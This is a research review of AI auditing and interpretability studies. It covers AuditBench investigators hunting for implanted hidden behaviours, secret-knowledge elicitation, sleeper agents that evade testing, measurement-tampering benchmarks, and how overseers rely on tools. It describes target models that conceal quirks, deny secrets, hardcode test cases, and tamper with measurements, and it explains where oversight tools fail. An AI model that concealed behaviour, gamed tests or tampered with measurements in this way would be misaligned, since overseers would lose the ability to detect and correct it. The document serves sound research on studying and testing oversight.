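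Irrelevant output from a tool can also mislead investigators. Investigators who read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many questions as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators without Petri almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so they had little to do with many of the implanted behaviours. The summaries helped investigators identify a target that defers to users' mistakes, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But success on a target that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Honesty steering misled investigators in a similar way, by causing the target to admit to faults it didn't have.

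The last cause is that investigators have difficulty turning evidence into a hypothesis. The sparse-autoencoder feature about the format of programming problems was a good clue to the target that hardcodes test cases, but only for an investigator who had already thought of hardcoding. Black-box evidence can fail in the same way. One target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators who read them reported sycophancy instead.

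Each cause suggests a different remedy. Automating the tool addresses underuse, filtering its output addresses noise, and a more capable investigator might form better hypotheses. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, so the size of the gap in AuditBench reflects the investigator as much as the tools.

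### Static checks

The team had tuned its tools with two quick checks, which run a tool on fixed prompts without an investigator.

In the single-turn check, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of the tool's output at once and makes ten predictions, which the team grades in the same way as an investigator's. In the strong-evidence check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the implanted behaviour and reads each piece of output separately. It judges whether the piece reveals the behaviour or points close enough to it that follow-up questions would probably uncover it. The tool succeeds on a target if at least 10% of the pieces pass.

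Tools that did well on these checks often failed to improve the investigations. For example, the team tried nine strengths of honesty steering and chose 0.75 because it produced plenty of strong evidence while the replies stayed coherent. Investigators that used it at that strength did 13 points worse than those with chat alone. The check rewards output that points to the true behaviour but doesn't penalise output that points somewhere else.

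The checks remove most opportunities for failure. The tool always runs, so nobody can underuse it, and the judge in the strong-evidence check only has to recognise a behaviour it already knows. The checks can therefore help diagnose why a tool fails in investigations. If the tool's output passes the strong-evidence check but Haiku can't name the behaviour in the single-turn check, the problem is probably in forming hypotheses. If Haiku can name the behaviour but investigators still do no better with the tool, underuse or distraction is a more likely explanation.

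The three causes leave out the case where a tool produces good evidence of flattery that an investigator would notice in chat anyway. The tool then passes both checks but adds nothing, even for a perfect investigator.

A further limitation is that all 12 targets used for development had learned to conceal their behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, so the team never tuned a tool on targets trained with KTO. The white-box tools later lowered success on those KTO-trained targets. That may be a coincidence, since KTO also made the targets harder for most other tools, but a more varied development set might have exposed the problem before the full experiment.

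### Giving the evidence directly to the overseer

In the secret-knowledge experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools helped much more consistently. Besides the target that follows instructions in Base64, the study used two other target models. One gives hints in a guessing game about a secret word that it must never say. The other answers questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.

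For these two targets the overseer was Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. It received a single exchange with the target and the output of one tool, and had one guess. The next table shows the results when the prompt pressed the target to reveal its secret. For the hidden instruction, the figure is the similarity, from 0 to 100, between the true instruction and the best of five guesses. The other figures are percentages of correct guesses.

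| What the overseer saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With words closest to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| With labelled sparse-autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| With prefilled replies | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| With messages the target wrote as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

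Auditors did better with every white-box tool than with the exchange alone, sometimes by a wide margin, but no white-box tool came close to the black-box methods on the hidden instruction. The best white-box tool differed between secrets, so an auditor would not know in advance which to choose.

All the tools were nearly useless for the secret word, because a target can refuse to reveal a word without first working out what it is. If the information plays no part in the reply, there may be nothing in the activations to read. When the prompt instead asked for a hint, the target had to use the word. The exchange alone then led to the right guess 42.1% of the time, and the white-box tools raised this to between 62.4% and 85.1%. (On ordinary prompts they were less reliable for the hidden instruction, where two of the four methods lowered the score.)

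As a placebo, the researchers also ran the same tools on the original model, which had never learned the secret, and gave the output to the overseer. For the secret word, success fell from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%, depending on the tool. The gains therefore came from the content of the evidence. But an irrelevant report often led the overseer to abandon answers it would otherwise have got right.

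This experiment is close to a static check, and its design avoids all three causes of the tool-to-agent gap. The overseer couldn't underuse the tool because the tool's output was already in its prompt. For the two more complicated secrets, the researchers split the overseer's work into several stages because seeing about 200 feature descriptions at once might have confused it. The overseer also needed little imagination because it knew it was looking for a word, an instruction or one of two genders, whereas AuditBench's investigators had to discover what sort of thing was wrong.

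The comparison condition was also weaker. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation, but their overseer could not hold one. The two studies therefore don't conflict. White-box tools substantially helped a weak overseer with one transcript and a narrow question, but gave little or no help to an agent that could hold a conversation and had an open-ended question.

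Cywiński and colleagues report that, in an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples connected with the secret. This biased the secret-word model's activations towards the word in general, so white-box methods worked unrealistically well on it. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

### The traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how strong such a bias can be. They take a target and the original model from which its developers made it, and run both on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the implanted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they calculate

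average difference = average of (target's activation − original model's activation)

The average difference in activations on random text pointed clearly to the subject of the training, although a model that had learned only to behave oddly in certain situations should show little consistent difference there. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the researchers translated the difference into words and got "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also added the difference to a target's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write something like a manual for baking cakes.

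The researchers then gave these results to an investigator built on GPT-5, which could also question both models. They tested it on 33 targets made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The investigator was more than twice as good as investigators with chat alone at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

This uplift may overstate how much the tool would improve oversight. Minder and colleagues trace the bias to training examples that all share a theme. The model learns a constant push towards that theme because it helps on every example. When they removed the push, the model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated text, which suggests a form of overfitting. Detecting the push does reveal what the training data was about, but a model that picked up a flaw from a small part of a vast and varied dataset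 may have no such push.

AuditBench's results fit this account fairly well. Its document-trained targets learned from 40,000 texts on one theme, while half of the conversations used to train its transcript-trained targets were ordinary. White-box tools helped only with the document-trained targets. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split. Its white-box method takes the difference between a target's weights and the original model's, and keeps only the strongest direction in that difference. On AuditBench, the method greatly improved results for document-trained targets, but results for transcript-trained targets stayed near the baseline. However, the two groups differ in more than the variety of their training data, so a shared theme is only one possible explanation.

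Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the bias, but in some cases it also weakened what the target had learned. A behaviour that the target barely has will be harder for any tool to find.

### The same behaviour, implanted differently

To separate the strength of a behaviour from the way a model acquired it, researchers need targets that show the behaviour equally often but learned it by different methods. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 such targets in *The Model Organism Lottery*. (A "model organism" is a model with an implanted behaviour.) They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters.

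Each quirk exists in seven variants. Six come from extra training at the end of a model's development, using transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. A preference pair contains two replies and teaches the model to favour one. For the seventh variant, the team took OLMo2-1B, whose full training data is public, altered some of its original preference pairs to favour the quirk, and repeated the training stage that used them. This integrated variant is meant to resemble a model that acquired the quirk by accident. The team adjusted the training so that nearly all variants of a quirk showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated one.

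Despite this matching, the variants differed widely in how easily white-box tools revealed the quirk. The integrated variant was usually among the hardest to interpret, but the ranking of training methods otherwise changed between quirks, between tools, and between OLMo and a second model, Gemma 3 1B. Even with the same quirk, method and strength, targets trained on machine-written data were harder to interpret than those trained on data from existing sources. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation is unlikely to be noise.

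The team made 96 more targets by distillation. They had a target with a quirk generate replies, then trained a different base model on those replies until it showed the quirk too. The table gives the success rate with an activation oracle, averaged over quirks and base models.

| How the target acquired the quirk | Success with activation oracle |
| --- | --- |
| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
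| Trained directly, integrated variant | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a transcript-trained target | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a document-trained target | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a target with extra preference training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated target | 4.8% |

A researcher could report that activation oracles find a quirk about 40% of the time or about 5% of the time, depending on how she trained the target models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data leaves a trace in the model. A distilled target lacks this trace because it learns the quirk from fairly ordinary replies.

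The study by Szablewski and colleagues casts doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a remedy. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing made the oracle clearly less successful in two, clearly more successful in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the findings of Minder and colleagues. Mixing may have helped in the earlier study partly because it weakened the behaviour, whereas Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirk, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

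These models are very small and have trivial quirks, and the effect of training method could be different in a large model that deceives its users. The main tests also favoured the tools by comparing each target with the original model. The tools generally did worse without that comparison, and an auditor of a new frontier model may have no earlier version that is free of the flaw.

### Why the same tools can fail on natural behaviours

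An activation oracle raised success on many of AuditBench's easier targets, but the same kind of tool gave no uplift when Karvonen and colleagues asked predictors about behaviours that nobody had implanted. Part of the likely explanation is that narrow training tends to leave traces of the implanted behaviour in the target's activations even when the target isn't displaying it. AuditBench's reading tools could succeed only if such traces were present, because they used 50 generic prompts chosen without knowledge of the behaviour. A natural mistake, such as misreading a function because its variable names are misleading, may leave no trace until a prompt elicits it.

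The overseer also has a different question to answer. In an audit of an implanted behaviour, a topic name such as "AI regulation" can be enough of a hint for an investigator who has no idea where to start, because she can then ask the target about it. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors already had a transcript that plainly showed the behaviour. They needed to know which part of the prompt had caused it, and they could not learn that from a list of topics taken from the same transcript.

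Implanted behaviours also leave more for the tool to reveal. AuditBench's targets were trained not to disclose their behaviour in conversations about it, so their outputs contained limited evidence of it. The natural behaviours came from models without this training, and a capable reader could infer a lot from the text alone.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Researchers could give predictors AuditBench's targets and ask which prompt edits would stop the implanted behaviour. If white-box tools helped, the training would be the more likely explanation for their failure on natural behaviours, and if they failed again, the more likely explanation would be the type of question. Researchers could also run a blind audit of an unmodified model for a documented quirk that the investigator had never read about. The answer key would be less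 complete than for an implanted behaviour, since an unmodified model has other quirks that nobody has recorded.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on targets made with several training methods, because nobody knows which method best matches the difficulty of future frontier models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest adding distilled targets, which take few resources to make and are hard to interpret. They also ask researchers to report, for every benchmark, how often the targets show their implanted behaviour.

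## Tasks on which inspecting outputs cannot succeed

In most of the audits described so far, investigators could find at least some of the implanted behaviours by talking to the target. Success with a white-box tool on such a task does not show that the overseer needed internal evidence. For example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found that both black-box and interpretability methods could uncover a target's secret word.

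Researchers can remove this ambiguity with a task that cannot be solved by inspecting the model's outputs. Such tasks are also worth studying for a practical reason because, according to *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning when a bad behaviour is easy to elicit and detect.

### Two models with the same outputs

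Suppose an overseer receives a model that is either sound or flawed, and both candidates would give the same output on every input she can test. Let y stand for all the outputs she observes. Bayes' rule gives her probability that the model is flawed:

P(flawed | y) = P(y | flawed) P(flawed) / [P(y | flawed) P(flawed) + P(y | sound) P(sound)]

Because the candidates behave identically, P(y | flawed) equals P(y | sound), and this factor cancels. The two prior probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

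P(flawed | y) = P(flawed)

Testing has not changed the tester's probability that the model is sound. If 70% of such models are sound, the best she can do is call every model sound and be right 70% of the time on average. Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't help, because a sound model and an unsound one would have given the same replies. The result also holds for models that sample their replies at random, provided the sound and unsound models give each reply with the same probability.

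Inspecting the outputs therefore cannot improve an overseer's accuracy, so an overseer who reliably scores above 70% must be getting information from somewhere else. That information may come from the target's internals or from a clue left by accident, such as a file name. Experimenters still need a group without the tool, because a score well above 70% in that group would show that such a clue exists.

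White-box tools may also fail on these tasks. A flaw that stays dormant on every available input may leave no trace in the model's activations on those inputs. A probe of those activations would then be as uninformative as the outputs, and the overseer would have to study the weights or find an input that triggers the flaw.

### Failures too rare for testing

Usually a flawed model does fail on some inputs, but the overseer has not tried them. If it fails on one in 10,000 prompts and she tests 10,000 random prompts, the chance that she sees no failure is

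(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

The outputs provide some evidence in this case. An overseer who started with a 50% probability that the model has this flaw should lower it to 27% after 10,000 clean tests. With about 30,000 tests, the chance of missing the flaw falls to 5%. But if the model fails on one prompt in ten million, 10,000 tests will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time, so a clean result should barely change her estimate.

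This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use and that the overseer recognises failures. A targeted search may find the flaw much sooner, but no number of tests will reveal it if the trigger never appears in them. The sleeper agents with the 2024 trigger would have passed any number of tests whose prompts gave the year as 2023.

### Inputs, labels and computing power

Whether inspecting outputs provably cannot help an overseer depends on which inputs she can test, which labels she has and how much computing power she can use.

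A single new input might distinguish two models that agree on all the available inputs, but their disagreement helps an overseer identify the sound model only if she has some idea of the right answer. Suppose one model classifies a statement as true, the other classifies it as false, and she has no idea which is correct. She would be equally likely to see this disagreement whichever model was sound, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change her probability that either model is the sound one.

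An overseer with unlimited computing power could try every possible input, but cryptographic results show that some differences between models are infeasible to find by testing. Computational limits also matter when the evidence comes from a model's internals. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a model that predicts good sensor readings, either because the outcome is good or because somebody has tampered with the sensors. ARC has looked for training methods that rely only on tampering being conceptually different from the normal cause of good readings.

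### Professors, nurses and gender

Samuel Marks proposes a simple form of the problem in a forum post, *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*. Two classifiers give the same answer on every input in an "ambiguous" set, but only one of them works in the intended way. The overseer must identify the one that will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs. In the hard version, she has no task inputs outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, she has inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but no labels for them. In both versions, she may examine the classifiers' activations.

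Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a method for the hard version called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They used a public dataset of professional biographies, and their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier trained on this set can score equally well by learning profession or gender. They built one on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and applied SHIFT in four steps:

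1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set. The contribution is the increase in the classifier's error when the feature is set to zero, which they approximated from gradients. This step selected 67 features.
2. Read the text that activates each feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née".
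3. Switch off those 55 features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous set with the features still switched off.

The evaluation used a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If a classifier does not use gender, its predictions on this set should match the gender label about 50% of the time.

| Method | Uses balanced labels | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
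| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best neurons removed | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best features removed | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced set | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

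With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced labels, which SHIFT never used. Choosing features to remove by human judgement also worked as well as using the balanced labels to pick the 55 features that most influenced gender predictions. The researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

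With the concept bottleneck, the classifier's only inputs are a biography's similarities to each of 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". This closed more than two-thirds of the gap between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data. Much of the improvement could therefore be achieved by specifying what the classifier should use, without finding out what it was using by mistake. However, this method also reads Pythia's activations, so it is not a black-box comparison.

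SHIFT shows that people can use internal evidence to correct a classifier when the labelled data cannot reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence that they can discover the problem. Marks and colleagues, who judged the features, had chosen the dataset because of its gender labels, so they knew what to look for. They also measured how well the edited classifier performed, rather than whether an overseer could tell which of two classifiers was sound.

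A commenter on Marks's post raised another objection. The researchers interpreted the features using a large collection of general text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. In the hard version, the overseer should not have examples from the task that separate the two explanations, and this text may contain something close to them. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would have worked about as well, since a feature that responds only to female pronouns is easy to recognise. Strictly, those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses. Marks considers that hypothesis far-fetched here but expects similar doubts to be more serious with larger models and subtler behaviours.

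Later studies have mostly used the task to compare tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general sparse autoencoders with specialised ones and reported a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a faster way of selecting features on three language models. This method was about as accurate as SHIFT but needed fewer features and much less computing time. Since SHIFT with retraining had already reached the ceiling on the original model, the task leaves little room to show that a new tool is more accurate.

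Marks himself expects the method to fail on harder cases. Suppose one classifier judges whether statements are true and the other judges whether smart people would believe them. The overseer might find a feature for "true according to smart humans" but be unable to tell it from a feature for "true". Interpreting the features would then be as hard as the original problem.

### Models with a truthful and an untruthful persona

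*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests whether a probe can recover the right answer when the model's output is wrong. The researchers trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In one addition task, when the prompt contains "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. Training eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

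The overseer can check only easy questions with Alice in the prompt. On these questions the model's output matches the truth, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect the truth or to predict the output. The researchers tested the probe on hard questions with Bob in the prompt to find out which it had learned. As in a sandwiching experiment, they measured how much of the gap in AUROC between a floor and a ceiling the probe recovered.

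A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers sets the floor (an average AUROC of 0.53), and a probe trained on correct answers to hard questions with Alice sets the ceiling (0.87). The best method scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. So the probes mostly tracked the truth, even when the questions were harder than any in their training data and the model's output was wrong.

Probes on the middle layers generalised well, but those on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's output. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well on its training distribution as the best layer's probe. This rule does not require Bob's answers, so a real overseer could follow it.

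Performance also depended on the wording of the prompts. When the wording varied, the average gap recovered on one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 63% to 41%. Most of the decline came from probes trained without labels, which recovered almost nothing. Probes trained with labels declined much less.

A second approach uses an anomaly detector to flag unusual activations instead of trying to recover the answer. The detector learns what activations look like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It must have responded to more than Bob's name, because the name appeared in every dataset but performance varied. For one version of the detector, AUROC was at least 0.99 on the eight datasets where the model had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob, and only 0.79 to 0.88 on the other three. The detector identifies the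 untruthful persona rather than individual wrong answers, so it can also flag Bob when he is right.

*MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models to test a newer elicitation method on larger models, including Llama-3-70B. It adds a useful measure of how often a method reports hidden knowledge that the model does not have. However, it describes the benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, which does not match the original 12 datasets, so its results may not be directly comparable to the original results.

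### Measurements that have been tampered with

An overseer who cannot observe an outcome directly may rely on several measurements of it, such as test results or camera images. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets that include cases where every measurement is positive but the desired outcome did not occur. They call these cases fake positives, as opposed to real positives, where every measurement is positive and the outcome did occur.

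In the simplest dataset, a short Python program starts with a diamond in a vault. Lines of code representing a robber and a protector then act on the vault. Three measurements check the maximum shine of the vault's contents, their maximum hardness, and whether the printed contents include "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and passes the hardness check, while altered code falsifies the other two measurements.

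The overseer has a trusted set of simple examples without tampering and a larger untrusted set. For the untrusted examples, she has the inputs and measurements but not the truth, as in Marks's relaxed version. She also has a language model trained to predict the measurements. Since the measurements are the same for real and fake positives, even a perfect predictor's outputs would not help her tell them apart. The researchers score each detection method by its AUROC at separating real positives from fake ones.

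One of the more successful methods uses examples of failed tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, then used it to look for signs of tampering when all the measurements were positive.

| Dataset | What the measurements are meant to show | Result |
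| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The probe for failed tampering does best, but is far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | The same probe beats the baselines, but stays well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | No method beats the simplest baselines |

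The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues describe none of the methods as close to it on the diamond dataset in their main results, but describe four as close in a summary table. The two datasets with the weakest results contain no cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence. Roger and colleagues do not know whether their methods failed because of this or a more general weakness. They also used fixed examples, so no model was trying to avoid detection.

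Marks considers measurement tampering the most promising use for SHIFT-like methods. A classifier has to represent the cameras to predict what they show, but it may not need to represent them to predict whether the diamond is safe. The overseer might therefore be able to tell which of the two a classifier predicts, even if she could not judge individual cases. Marks thinks the benchmark is a good test for the field and worries that tools that fail it will do poorly elsewhere.

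### Cues that the overseer does not suspect

All these methods work better if somebody already has an idea of what might be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on cues unrelated to the task. The cues were a striped pattern, a blurred background, and a hospital tag on X-rays of one age group. They confirmed that a classifier relied on a cue by adding the cue to images from other classes and checking that at least 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class.

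Besides heatmaps, they tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a concept named by the user affects the output, and training-point ranking lists the most influential training examples. When the researchers knew the cue and used images that contained it, heatmaps and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.

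The researchers simulated an overseer who does not know the cue by comparing explanations from the flawed classifier with those from a normal one, using only images without the cue. If the two sets look alike, they give her no reason for concern. None of the methods conclusively revealed the flaw. This is unsurprising for heatmaps, which cannot highlight a tag that is not in the X-ray. Concept activation is limited because the user must think of a concept before she can test it.

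The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for use. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible misleading cues. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the problem. Even with the warning, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues.

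Heatmaps can also cause false alarms by highlighting a cue, such as a tag, that a normal classifier does not use. An overseer who already suspects that the classifier relies on that cue might then reject a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for cues the user does not know about. It proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. But people can fail to notice a detectable difference in an explanation, so this conclusion does not overturn the result with human participants.

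### Artificial restrictions and hidden labels

When inspecting outputs cannot help an overseer, a white-box tool's gain cannot come from what Erramilli calls a redundant signal, which is internal evidence that repeats what the prompt or the outputs already show. If there are equal numbers of sound and flawed models, the experimenter knows in advance that an overseer without the tool should score 50%. Audits lack both advantages when the models reveal their behaviour in conversation.

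In the three main test beds, however, this depends on rules that an overseer could easily break.

| Test bed | What the overseer may use | How she could find the answer without internal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professors and nurses | Biographies of male professors and female nurses | Write a biography of a male nurse and see how the model classifies it |
| Quirky models | Easy questions with "Alice" | Replace "Bob" with "Alice" in a hard question |
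| Diamond in a vault | The program and its measurements | Work out from the code whether the diamond is still there |

The rules are reasonable because the tasks stand in for cases where no such shortcut exists. But experimenters have to enforce them if the overseer is a person or an AI agent that can act freely. A capable language model could probably solve many of the diamond programs just by reading them, so an experimenter measuring uplift on this task would have to hide the program and show the overseer only the tool's report.

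The experimenters also have labels that the overseer lacks, and these can influence which method they choose. Roger and colleagues state that they used the true labels on the untrusted data to select techniques for the main paper. An overseer could not select techniques this way, so the reported methods may look better than one she would have chosen. To avoid this, researchers can fix the method before they see the labels, or give the task to a team that never sees them.

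Outside the laboratory, nobody has the labels, so an overseer who reports a flaw may be unable to convince anyone else. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on the model's behaviour to be persuasive. For example, malign reasoning found in the internals would be more convincing if it also predicted what the model does. Marks suggests a use that could meet this requirement. If a tool shows that a model's output depends on a particular camera in a suspicious way, the overseer can inspect that camera for tampering and may find evidence that others can check.

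## Telling appropriate reliance from deference

Suppose an overseer judges 60% of cases correctly on her own, and a tool suggests verdicts that are correct in 70% of them. If she copies every verdict, her accuracy rises by ten percentage points. An experiment that measured only uplift would count this as a success. But she no longer adds anything to the tool, and if it fails on a new kind of target, she will make the same mistakes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* notes that research on AI-assisted decisions often conflates people's reliance on a system with the quality of their decisions.

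Deference is sometimes the right choice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes errors that follow a pattern people can learn to spot from errors that look random. If a tool is more accurate than the overseer and all its errors are random, copying it is the best she can do, but then she isn't needed. She is useful only if she can sometimes tell that the tool is wrong, and her average score doesn't show whether she can.

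### Two judgements on every case

To find out, the experimenter needs to know what the overseer would have decided without the tool. Research on how people take advice has a standard procedure for this, the judge-advisor sequence:

1. The overseer studies the case and records a first verdict.
2. She sees the tool's output.
3. She records a final verdict, which may be the same.

Schemmer and colleagues define two measures on this sequence, both limited to cases in which only the overseer or only the tool is right at first. When the two agree, an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the overseer relied on the tool or on her own judgment.

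relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first verdicts she corrects by following the tool / cases where the tool is right and her first verdict is wrong

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first verdicts she keeps / cases where the tool is wrong and her first verdict is right

An overseer who always defers has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. One who ignores the tool has the reverse.

Here is a hypothetical set of 200 audits:

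| | Cases | Final verdict follows the tool | Final verdict keeps her own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool right, overseer wrong | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Tool wrong, overseer right | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Both right | 80 | – | – |
| Both wrong | 20 | – | – |

Her RAIR is 45/60 = 0.75 and her RSR is 16/40 = 0.40. With the tool, she changes 45 verdicts from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, a net gain of 21 that raises her accuracy from 60% to 70.5%.

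Now suppose the tool is right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements and wrong in 70, and she follows it at the same rates as before. On average it corrects 22.5 verdicts and spoils 42, and her accuracy falls by 9.75 points. She has used the tool in exactly the same way. The change in accuracy depends on the mix of cases as well as on her behaviour:

change in accuracy = [RAIR × (cases where only the tool is right) − (1 − RSR) × (cases where only she is right)] / all cases

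Even the 10.5-point gain is little evidence of good judgement on her part. She would have gained 10 points by copying every verdict, so deciding when to follow the tool added only half a point.

The two measures are most informative together. Someone who follows the tool at random in a fraction q of disagreements has an expected RAIR of q and an expected RSR of 1 − q, so the sum is 1 for any q. The overseer above is slightly selective, because she follows 75% of the correct reports she disagrees with and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives a sum of 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15.

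Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with a model's verdict. One group also saw LIME's highlights of the words that influenced the model's verdict. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people without highlights followed it about 28% of the time if it was wrong and about 30% if it was correct, so they mostly kept their first answers either way. Their high RSR is therefore weaker evidence that they could recognise wrong advice than Schemmer and colleagues took it to be. With highlights, the figures were about 31% and 39%, which is better evidence of some selectivity.

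A sum above 1 still doesn't prove that the overseer weighed the tool's evidence. She may follow the tool whenever she feels unsure, without reading its report, and this also produces a sum above 1 if she tends to be unsure when she is wrong. A comparison group that sees only the tool's verdict, as in this experiment, helps to distinguish weighing the evidence from following the tool when unsure. If the group with the full report is more selective, the report's content probably made the difference.

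### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

An ideal overseer would also follow some wrong reports, because she can't always tell which ones are wrong. Suppose that in the 100 disagreements, the tool's evidence is specific in 50 and vague in 50, and the tool is right in 45 of the specific cases and 15 of the vague ones. If she has only this information, her best policy is to follow the tool when its evidence is specific and ignore it when it is vague, which gives the right verdict in 45 + 35 = 80 cases. She would accept five wrong reports and reject 15 correct ones, for a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.875.

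Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this limit into their measures. (Guo and Hullman, two members of the team, also worked on the later framework for valuing explanations.) They define an overseer's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The overseer in the example has a reliance level of 69%, against 50% for the ideal one, so she over-relies. The framework then splits her lost points into two parts, using four scores. In the example, each is a number of correct verdicts among the 100 disagreements:

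- The baseline, R∅, is the better of always following the tool and never following it. Here it is 60.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal overseer's score of 80.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score for someone who must follow the tool exactly as often as the real overseer does. She would follow it in all 50 specific cases and 19 vague ones, and be right in 45 + 5.7 + 21.7 = 72.4 on average.
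- The real overseer's score, B, is 45 + 16 = 61.

The two kinds of loss are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R∅) = 7.6 / 20 = 38%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R∅) = 11.4 / 20 = 57%

She captures the remaining 5% of the possible gain. Following the tool less often would help her somewhat, but learning which reports to follow would help more. RAIR and RSR alone can't show this, because they don't measure how well anyone could have done.

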